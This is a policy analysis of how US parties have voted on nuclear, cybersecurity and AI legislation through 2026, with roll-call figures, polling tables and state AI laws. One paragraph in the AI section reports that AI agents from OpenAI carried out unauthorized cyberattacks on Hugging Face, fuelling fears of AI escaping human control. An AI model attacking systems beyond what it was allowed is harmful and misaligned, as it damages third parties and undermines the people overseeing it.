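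One of the six bills would let the NRC's independent safety committee decline some reviews and direct it toward new and significant issues. Democrats warned that this bill could sideline independent experts, while Republicans argued that the whole package would speed up construction (Portuondo 2026, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*). Another bill, led by Florida Democrat Kathy Castor, would make the Energy Department publish its reactor decisions within 24 hours, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*.

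The House passed all six bills in November. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports votes of 397–2 on a bill about recycling used fuel and 394–3 on one about enriching uranium. The gap between the parties was therefore at most about 2 points on either bill. None of the six would reinstate Hanson or end White House review of the commission's decisions.

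## Does a national-security case keep cybersecurity bipartisan?

In 2012 a bill to protect power grids, banks and water systems from hackers had sponsors in both parties and support from top military and intelligence officials, but it failed twice in the Senate. Since then Congress has agreed fairly easily on cybersecurity laws that gave companies legal protection, created an agency or shut out foreign suppliers. It has rarely agreed to make American companies secure their own systems. The agency responsible for much of this work has also lost Republican support, mostly because of a dispute over elections and online speech.

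### The bill of 2012

The bill's main sponsors were Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut independent who sat with the Democrats, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. It covered only systems whose failure could cause mass casualties, catastrophic economic loss or serious harm to national security. Under the original version, government and industry would have drafted security standards together, and the systems' owners would eventually have been required to meet them.

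The case for making the standards mandatory was that owners don't bear the full cost of an attack. Suppose a power company can spend $10 million to remove a 5 percent chance of an attack that would cost the company $50 million and its customers $1 billion. On average, that would save the company only $2.5 million, so it has little reason to pay, even though its customers would save $50 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed the mandate, so the sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered companies that met them partial immunity from lawsuits after an attack. The Chamber still objected. Its chief lobbyist, Bruce Josten, argued that companies would shift resources from effective security to meeting government mandates, according to Dark Reading's *Chamber of Commerce puts weight behind defeat of cybersecurity bill*. The sponsors replied that they were "baffled," because the Chamber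 had recommended voluntary incentives in a 2011 paper (Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*). But companies had some reason to doubt that the standards would stay voluntary. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, complained that the revised bill still gave agencies broad new powers to regulate (*BRT CEO Letter to Senate Leaders Regarding Provisions in S. 3414*). Technology companies mostly favored the legislation, according to Congressional Digest.

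Republican opponents also doubted that the Department of Homeland Security could do the job. Charles Grassley of Iowa pointed to its program for securing chemical plants, which had cost nearly $500 million over five years but had only just begun approving security plans for more than 4,000 sites. He said nobody disputed the need to act on cybersecurity (Congressional Record, *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, 2012).

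On August 2 the Senate voted 52–46 to end debate, eight votes short of the 60 it needed. According to the names listed in the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012), 47 of the 53 members of the Democratic caucus voted yes, as did 5 of the 45 Republicans present, a gap of 78 percentage points. Majority Leader Harry Reid was one of the six Democrats who voted no, a customary step that let him bring the motion back.

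A virus then wiped 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and attackers disrupted the websites of major American banks for weeks. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor." When the Senate voted again in November, the motion got 51 votes, one fewer than before (Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*). The new attacks did not win over senators who already accepted the threat but disliked the proposed remedy.

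Senators may have disagreed less about standards than the votes suggest, because they were also fighting about procedure. Republicans complained that Reid had blocked their amendments, and Reid objected that they wanted to use the bill to repeal banking rules. He also said that the Chamber was telling Republicans to wait for something better, and conceded in the Congressional Record that they might get it.

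### What companies accepted in 2015

Three years later they did, with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which set no security standards. Republican Roy Blunt of Missouri told the Senate that it "only encourages sharing; it doesn't require it" (Congressional Record (2015)). Like the Year 2000 disclosure law of 1998, the act protected companies from some lawsuits and from antitrust rules when they shared information.

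If a bank finds hackers attacking it from a particular internet address, it can remove any customer details it knows to be irrelevant and send the address to a Homeland Security portal. The government can automatically pass the warning to other companies, which can block the address before the hackers reach them. The bank's report is exempt from public disclosure laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes, however, that most warnings in the automated program come from government agencies.

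The Senate passed the bill 74–21 in October 2015. Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who managed it with Republican Richard Burr of North Carolina, said it was the first bipartisan cybersecurity bill the Chamber had supported. Reid also voted for it but called it "far, far too weak" (Congressional Record).

This time most of the opposition came from Democrats. In the official roll call, 88 percent of Republicans and 67 percent of the Democratic caucus voted yes. Many opponents feared that companies would hand over customers' personal information and that intelligence agencies would get it. New America's *Senate Passes Dangerous Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2015) reports that civil-liberties groups, technology companies and dozens of security experts opposed the bill.

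Senators in both parties wanted stronger privacy rules. An amendment from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, would have made companies remove more personal information before sharing data, and it failed 41–55. One from Dean Heller, a Nevada Republican, would have made the government remove more of it, and failed 47–49 (Senate Democrats, *Wrap Up for Tuesday, October 27, 2015*). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, proposed denying immunity to companies that broke privacy promises to their customers. His amendment failed 32–65, with 10 Republicans, 21 Democrats and one independent in favor (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 282*).

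Congress put the final version into a year-end spending law, so it never had a separate final vote. Little evidence has since emerged to support the privacy fears. The Congressional Research Service says recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the law.

### How the defense bill carried cyber policy

In 2018 Congress turned an office in the Department of Homeland Security into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency helps protect civilian federal networks and advises companies and local governments, but it has little power to give companies orders. Neither chamber held a recorded vote on the law, and President Trump signed it that November.

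The defense bill of the same year created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, led by independent Senator Angus King of Maine and Republican Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin. Its 2020 report made more than 80 recommendations and supplied draft legislation for many of them. Congress put about 25 of the recommendations into the next defense bill. One created a national cyber director in the White House, and another let CISA subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable systems.

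The defense bill is a useful way to pass cyber provisions because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The armed services committees write the first drafts, other members add provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers settle a final text. Each chamber then usually votes on the whole text without amendments, so a member who dislikes one cyber provision would have to vote against military pay and weapons to stop it. But negotiators tend to leave out a provision if the chairman of the committee responsible for its subject opposes it, so a single chairman can keep a popular measure out of the bill.

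Votes on the defense bill are weak evidence of support for its individual provisions. Trump vetoed the bill that contained the Solarium provisions, mainly because it did not repeal Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what users post, and because it would rename bases that honored Confederates. The House overrode the veto 322–87 and the Senate 81–13, after a debate in which cybersecurity hardly came up.

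### Reporting an attack and preventing one

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires certain companies to tell CISA about a serious attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Hackers had recently broken into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds, and a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the East Coast.

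Negotiators left the reporting rule out of the 2021 defense bill. On March 1, 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent as part of a broader cybersecurity bill. The rule became law two weeks later in a spending package that the Senate had approved 68–31.

| Measure | What it asked of American companies | Senate vote | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act, 2012 | Meet voluntary security standards | 52–46, short of 60 | 78 points |
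| Information-sharing act, 2015 | Share warnings if they wished | 74–21 | 20 points |
| CISA's founding law, 2018 | Nothing | No recorded vote | None to measure |
| Incident-reporting bill, 2022 | Report serious attacks and ransom payments | Unanimous consent | None to measure |

The 2022 law departed from the voluntary approach of 2015 by requiring companies to report attacks, but it does not require them to prevent attacks. A pipeline operator with poor security could comply by reporting each break-in on time. Reporting is also much cheaper than replacing old equipment, and the law limits how courts and regulators can use the reports against the company. Even these duties had to wait for a detailed rule from CISA, which missed the October 2025 deadline.

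Congress has been more willing to impose strict rules when the target is a foreign company. Defense bills barred federal agencies from using software from the Russian company Kaspersky and from doing business with contractors that relied on equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. These rules cost American firms money, but Congress set aside billions of dollars to help small telephone carriers replace Chinese equipment. Lawmakers later made a similar security case for export controls on AI chips.

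Presidents have relied mostly on older laws to improve security inside American companies. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration used its existing powers to order pipeline companies to take protective measures. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency similarly told states to check cybersecurity when inspecting water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa, all with Republican attorneys general, sued along with water utilities' associations. A court paused the policy and EPA withdrew it. The challengers could oppose the policy without denying that hackers were a threat, because the case was about EPA's authority and who would pay.

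The security argument has therefore won bipartisan agreement mainly on spending, information sharing and foreign suppliers. The reporting law shows that it can also win support for a modest duty on American companies, at least after serious attacks and when the companies get legal protection. There is much less evidence that it can persuade both parties to require expensive precautions.

### How CISA became a partisan target

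Trump appointed CISA's first director, Chris Krebs. Before the 2020 election, the agency helped states secure their voting systems and ran a website correcting false rumors about voting. On November 12, while Trump was claiming that Democrats had stolen the election, CISA published a joint statement with state and local election officials calling the election "the most secure in American history." Trump fired Krebs five days later.

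Republican anger then spread to the agency's work on disinformation. During the 2020 campaign, CISA forwarded election officials' reports of false posts to social media companies, which decided whether to remove them. A report might concern a post that gave voters the wrong election date. Critics argued that a company could not treat a message from a Homeland Security agency like any other complaint, and that officials had also tried to influence what people could say about COVID-19. The Biden administration denied violating free speech and said the work had ended.

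In 2023 a federal appeals court found that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling 6–3 the next year because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries. The Court did not decide whether the agency's conduct was lawful. By then, more than 100 House Republicans had voted for an unsuccessful amendment to cut CISA's budget by a quarter.

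After Trump returned to office, CISA planned to remove about 1,300 people, including about half its full-time staff. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025), in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, linked the plan to White House anger over what it saw as the suppression of conservative views. The administration was cutting staff across the government, so this anger can't explain every lost job. By August 2026, nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or been fired. The acting director planned to hire 300 people to fill gaps, and House Democrats asked Congress's investigators to study the damage (Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

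The White House has also proposed cutting another $700 million from CISA in 2027, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026). Cuts already made have affected more than election work. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share warnings, says CISA now sends fewer alerts because it has less staff and money.

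### A popular law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the 2015 information-sharing law to last ten years. About two months before it expired, Lawfare (2025) described cybersecurity as one of the few remaining areas of bipartisanship. The votes fit that description, but the law lapsed on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began.

Congress revived the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 on November 12, 2025, and extended it through January 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). The act lapsed again for a few days until Trump signed a spending law on February 3 that retroactively extended it through September (Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026)). Another temporary spending bill moved the deadline to December 11 (DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends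 key cyber info-sharing law* (2026)).

The main obstacle is Paul, who now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will accept a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials, CISA. Tews (2025), in *Will Congress Allow One of the Nation's Critical Cybersecurity Laws to Lapse?*, also blames that confusion for the delay. The confusion probably doesn't fully explain Paul's position, since he voted against ending debate on the original bill in 2015, before the agency existed.

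Paul's position differs from his party's. Trump's cyber officials want a simple extension, and the House Homeland Security Committee, under Republican Andrew Garbarino of New York, unanimously approved a renewal through 2035. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Business Roundtable, which had objected to the 2012 bill, led the effort. The groups argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share warnings faster.

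The lapses may have done less harm than supporters feared. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the law's protections, companies might share less information and the market for cybersecurity services could collapse. Daniel has not seen much change in sharing, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new groups from starting. Companies may have kept sharing partly because they expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively, as it did.

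As of December 5, 2026, the law was due to expire in six days. The House's defense bill included the ten-year renewal, but the Senate's did not. Paul will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Peters is retiring. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, has cosponsored a ten-year extension.

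## Which AI measures have won support from both parties?

Republicans and Democrats have mostly agreed on AI measures that fund research, punish clear abuses or restrict sales to China. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to let outsiders test their systems or to report dangerous incidents, though members of both parties had introduced bills that would require this. Some states faced the question of how to regulate AI before Congress did, and they have gone further.

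### What divided state legislators

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state lawmaking on AI from 2019 to 2022, when legislatures considered about 150 bills and neither party had a settled position. They surveyed legislators and traced four laws or sets of laws through hearings and votes. They looked for four things that might split the parties: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area it falls into.

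| Trigger | Tended to unite the parties | Tended to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Secrecy, loss of privacy | Racial bias |
| Tool | Notice and consent | Reporting data on race, stronger regulation |
| Participants | Academics, industries that AI threatened | Businesses against civil rights groups |
| Policy area | Government's own use of AI | Private insurance |

In the survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They differed more over remedies. 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans chose formal government regulation, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Views also depended on how AI was used. About half of each party thought the risks of personalized recommendations, such as those on social media, outweighed the benefits, while 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans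 thought the same about police use of AI.

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial software shows how a sponsor can avoid a party fight. Some courts use such software to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Greg Chaney, a Republican, introduced a bill to require proof that the software was unbiased. At the House hearing, supporters said the software could introduce racial bias. A Republican colleague denied that the systems considered race or nationality, and a defense lawyers' representative said the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. Chaney then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The bill narrowly cleared committee, and he dropped the requirement to prove the software unbiased. The final version opened the software's documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets,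 and passed unanimously.

Chaney had help from the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want rules on software that might encourage such releases. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. This example interested some legislators who had opposed the bill and shifted the debate from criminal justice to how government uses software.

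Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping." A policy subsystem is the officials, interest groups and customary arguments involved in a subject such as insurance or policing. AI affects many subjects, so a sponsor can often choose which one to attach a bill to. This differs from the older idea of venue shopping, or choosing an institution, such as a court instead of a legislature.

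Two Colorado bills suggest that support from both parties depends on what a measure regulates. In 2021 the legislature passed a law on discrimination in insurers' use of AI on a party-line vote. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce had testified on one side, and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, some of the same Republicans supported stricter rules on facial recognition in schools and police departments. Six academics backed that bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. The researchers partly credit the academics and the bill's combination of policing and education. A simpler explanation is that the second bill restrained government agencies rather than private businesses.

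Support from both parties for one mild measure also did not guarantee their support for the next. In 2019, with support from both parties, Illinois required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. A 2021 amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it included no enforcement. The researchers suspect that some Democrats had accepted the first law hoping it would lead to stricter rules, while some Republicans had accepted it hoping it would prevent them.

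The survey is much weaker evidence than the case studies. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and got 129 responses, a rate of just under 2 percent, and legislators who answered may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if they had been chosen at random, the margin of error on the 6-point gap over social and ethical risks would be

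1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 43 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 84) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points, so the true gap could be as large as 22. The survey therefore can't establish that the parties agreed about the risks. The 33-point gap on police use is large enough to be more than chance. The case studies have another limitation, which is that they include only bills that became law, so they can't show what stopped the others.

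### Congress studies AI

Congress passed AI laws before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, became law in January 2021 as part of the same defense bill that included the cyber commission's recommendations. The act assigned work to agencies and universities but imposed no safety rules on developers.

In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer tried to prepare a broader law. With fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators, technology executives, researchers and advocates. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research. It left regulation mostly to the Senate's committees, and no comprehensive law followed.

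Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, say closing the hearings to the public was a serious mistake. They lead an advocacy group that objected at the time. Private meetings can make bargaining easier, as the "Secret Congress" argument suggests, but these took place before there was a bill to bargain over.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who also worked together on children's safety, proposed a firmer framework in September 2023. It called for an independent body to license developers of advanced models, and for companies to be legally responsible for harm. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing program. A company that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a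 day. Hawley's sponsorship shows that a Republican can support strict AI regulation, but it isn't evidence that many Republicans do.

The House was more cautious. In 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a task force with 12 members from each party, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its December report made 89 recommendations, mostly for existing agencies to deal with AI in their own fields. It did not settle whether federal law should override state law.

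In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. It used the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Mandatory reporting became a party issue. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. However, his administration continued voluntary testing by keeping the government's AI testing institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

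### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill received 215 Republican votes, and every Democrat who voted opposed it, leaving a 99-point gap in support between the parties. But the bill also dealt with taxes, Medicaid and much else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the AI moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

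Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, which helped it qualify for a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. Supporters said 50 different sets of rules would burden small companies and help China catch up. Opponents replied that Congress had no national rules to replace the state laws.

The opponents had little else in common. Democrats wanted more regulation of AI. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors defending their states' right to make their own laws. Child-safety groups feared losing protections for minors, and conservative populists such as Steve Bannon distrusted technology companies. Musicians had a particular interest in the law Tennessee unanimously passed in 2024 against using AI to imitate people's voices without permission.

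Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on children and voice imitation, but only if they did not burden AI too heavily. She withdrew her support a day later and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to do so. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removal, so the gap in support between the parties was about 2 points.

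The vote shows that this version of the moratorium had lost, but not that 99 senators opposed limits on state AI laws or favored regulating AI. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his compromise collapsed. A senator who wanted strict national rules and one who wanted Congress to stay out of the matter could both vote to remove it. The vote kept existing state laws in force and required nothing new from any company.

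### Preemption returns

In November 2025, Republican leaders again looked for a way to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, and Trump supported them. Democrats, state officials and some Republicans objected again, and the leaders gave up in early December.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order to weaken state AI laws without Congress. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that kept such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order also asked for a legislative proposal to preempt them. The proposal was to exempt state laws on certain subjects, including child safety, where preemption had met the most Republican resistance.

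The moratorium had offered supporters of regulation nothing in return for losing state laws. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a trade in a June 2026 draft bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have had to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and states could not have enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that the draft would have extended the cybersecurity information-sharing law through fiscal 2035.

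The draft divided Democrats. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some were willing to compromise while others wanted sweeping regulation, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan. House Democrats already had a panel preparing AI policies in case they won the midterms. The prospect of a majority probably made compromise less attractive, since they could expect better terms the next year. A safety group also told reporters that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

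### Two state laws on frontier AI

The state laws at stake included two aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

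The party split differed between the two states. California's Senate, with 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, gave SB 53 final approval by 29–8. If no Democrats voted against it, the gap between the percentages of each party voting yes was at least 80 points. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act 58–1. Democrats held only 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it, and the gap was at most 6 points. The New York Assembly passed it 119–22, with a gap of at most 58 points.

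New York's legislators had voted on a stricter bill than the one Hochul signed. Their version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed much larger fines, so a preference for mild rules doesn't explain why Republicans there were more supportive than those in California. Timing may be part of the reason, since New York voted in June 2025, before the Senate's moratorium vote, and California voted in September, after Trump had come out against state regulation. Republicans in a small minority may also support a bill that will pass without their votes. Whatever their reasons, some Republicans voted for demanding rules on frontier AI.

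### Chips for China

Both parties have shown more interest in keeping advanced AI chips from China than in regulating the American companies that use them. The Biden administration restricted exports of these chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Supporters argue that the chips would help China's military and its AI developers. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips, argues that the limits encourage Chinese companies to build their own.

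The sharpest disagreement has been between Congress and the White House. In 2025 Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its defense bill that October, but negotiators left it out of the final version after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

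In January 2026, House members of both parties supported two bills to limit China's access to chips. The House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control Chinese companies' use of restricted chips over the internet. Without such controls, those companies could rent computing power in another country instead of importing chips. The shares of Republicans and Democrats voting for the bill differed by at most about 13 percentage points. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill from its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

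Export controls cost an American company money, and that company, Nvidia, is one of the richest in the world. But they target a foreign rival, and their sponsors can defend them on grounds of national security, as Congress did with its ban on Huawei equipment. They also don't require Congress to decide how safe an AI model must be.

### The push for votes in September 2026

In July, Obernolte introduced a later form of his draft, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and four other original cosponsors. The bill, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would require independent audits, incident reports, risk management plans and "model cards" (documents describing a model). The requirements would depend on the developer's size. The sponsors still want national standards in place of differing state ones.

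Then AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) cites such unauthorized cyberattacks as a reason for growing fear that AI could escape human control. In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products could threaten human survival.

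Members of both parties responded to alarm over AI by calling for votes on their bills. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to take up their evaluation bill, arguing that the industry's own tests were not enough. Lieu promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that another group of senators was preparing a separate safety bill.

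On September 16, ten House members sent their leaders a letter urging immediate action and noting that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026) lists seven Democrats and three Republicans as signers. The Republicans were Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The letter was bipartisan, but three Republican signers are weak evidence of broad Republican support.

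Johnson had already signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for a six-week recess lasting until after the election. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation," and Trump was publicly dismissing the most serious warnings. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House did pass a bill that week on the electricity costs of data centers. It would require state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need, but not to adopt the idea.

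Johnson's refusal was one obstacle. Another was that lawmakers agreed on little about what to do, as *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported later that month. A testing program, an audit rule and a kill switch would each need different powers and impose different costs, and a member who supports one may oppose the others.

### How far the measures got

The amount of progress in Congress has depended heavily on what a measure would require. These are the main examples:

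| Measure | What it would do | Furthest point reached | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI initiative, 2021 | Coordinate federal research | Enacted in a defense bill | None of its own |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Remove intimate images, including AI fakes | Enacted | 409–2 in the House |
| Removal of the moratorium, 2025 | Keep state AI laws in force | Adopted by the Senate and kept in the final law | 99–1 |
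| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Give American buyers priority for chips | Passed by the Senate in a defense bill, then dropped | None of its own |
| Data center power bill, 2026 | Have states consider new electricity charges | Passed by the House | Separate House vote |
| Evaluation bill, 2025 | Test advanced AI before release | Introduced | None |
| Kill-switch bill | Require a way for people to shut AI down | Introduced | None |
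| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Require audits and incident reports | Introduced | None |

The last three bills have not had votes, so their support is uncertain. The FRONTIER Act might pass easily if leaders allowed a vote, as the genetic discrimination bill did in 2007 after years of delay. But that bill had more than 200 House cosponsors long before it passed, while the FRONTIER Act started with five. Sponsors of AI safety bills have not yet shown comparable support.

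### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control on January 3, 2027. They can then schedule the hearings and votes that Johnson refused, but with at most 56 Senate seats they will need Republican votes to pass most bills, and Trump can still veto them. Unfinished bills, including the FRONTIER Act, will expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

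Leading Democrats are now asking for more than the June draft offered. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who ran against Schumer for the Senate leadership, proposed mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He wanted to start with bills that already had support from both parties. In a letter to the two leadership candidates, John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a select committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

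Hickenlooper also argued that a committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" on AI. That argument may persuade Democrats, but it gives Republicans a reason not to help. A select committee with equal numbers from each party would be easier for Republicans to join than one designed to help Democrats win the next election.

In the post-election session, members were again trying to add chip export legislation to the defense bill. At a Senate hearing in early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's chips to China, the Associated Press reported. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has promised a wide investigation of Nvidia and of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export rules, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson,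 2026). Republicans who opposed the White House on chip sales may find it harder to keep doing so if the investigation becomes a Democratic case against the administration.

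## Do Republicans and Democrats differ over the risks of AI?

Majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters want more regulation of AI. But by autumn 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans, which had not been true a year earlier. Republicans cared more than Democrats about staying ahead of China. Voters had not settled on which party would handle AI better. The party gap varies so much with the question asked that polls taken days apart can seem to contradict each other.

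### Concern about AI

In 2025, almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in everyday life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, the Republican share had been about 15 points higher. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report similar agreement in an October 2025 online survey of adults.

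Surveys from autumn 2026 found Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans. They include YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its survey shows the smallest gap between the parties of the three.

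| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew, 2025, adults | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025, 2,519 adults | 49% | 47% | 2 points |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 18–21, 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| More anxious than hopeful | Navigator Research, October 1–5, 2026 | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
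| AI is bad for society | ABC News, October 2026, adults | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | ABC News, October 2026, adults | 40% | 24% | 16 points |

Question wording explains some of the change. Pew counted anyone who was more concerned than excited, while YouGov counted only people who called the risks very serious. But Eom and colleagues also used a strict measure and found almost no gap between the parties in 2025.

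YouGov offers better evidence that opinion changed, because it asked the same question in two different years. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Ideology is not the same as party, but the two are now closely correlated. The tie Pew found in 2025 may have occurred as rising concern among Democrats passed the level among Republicans.

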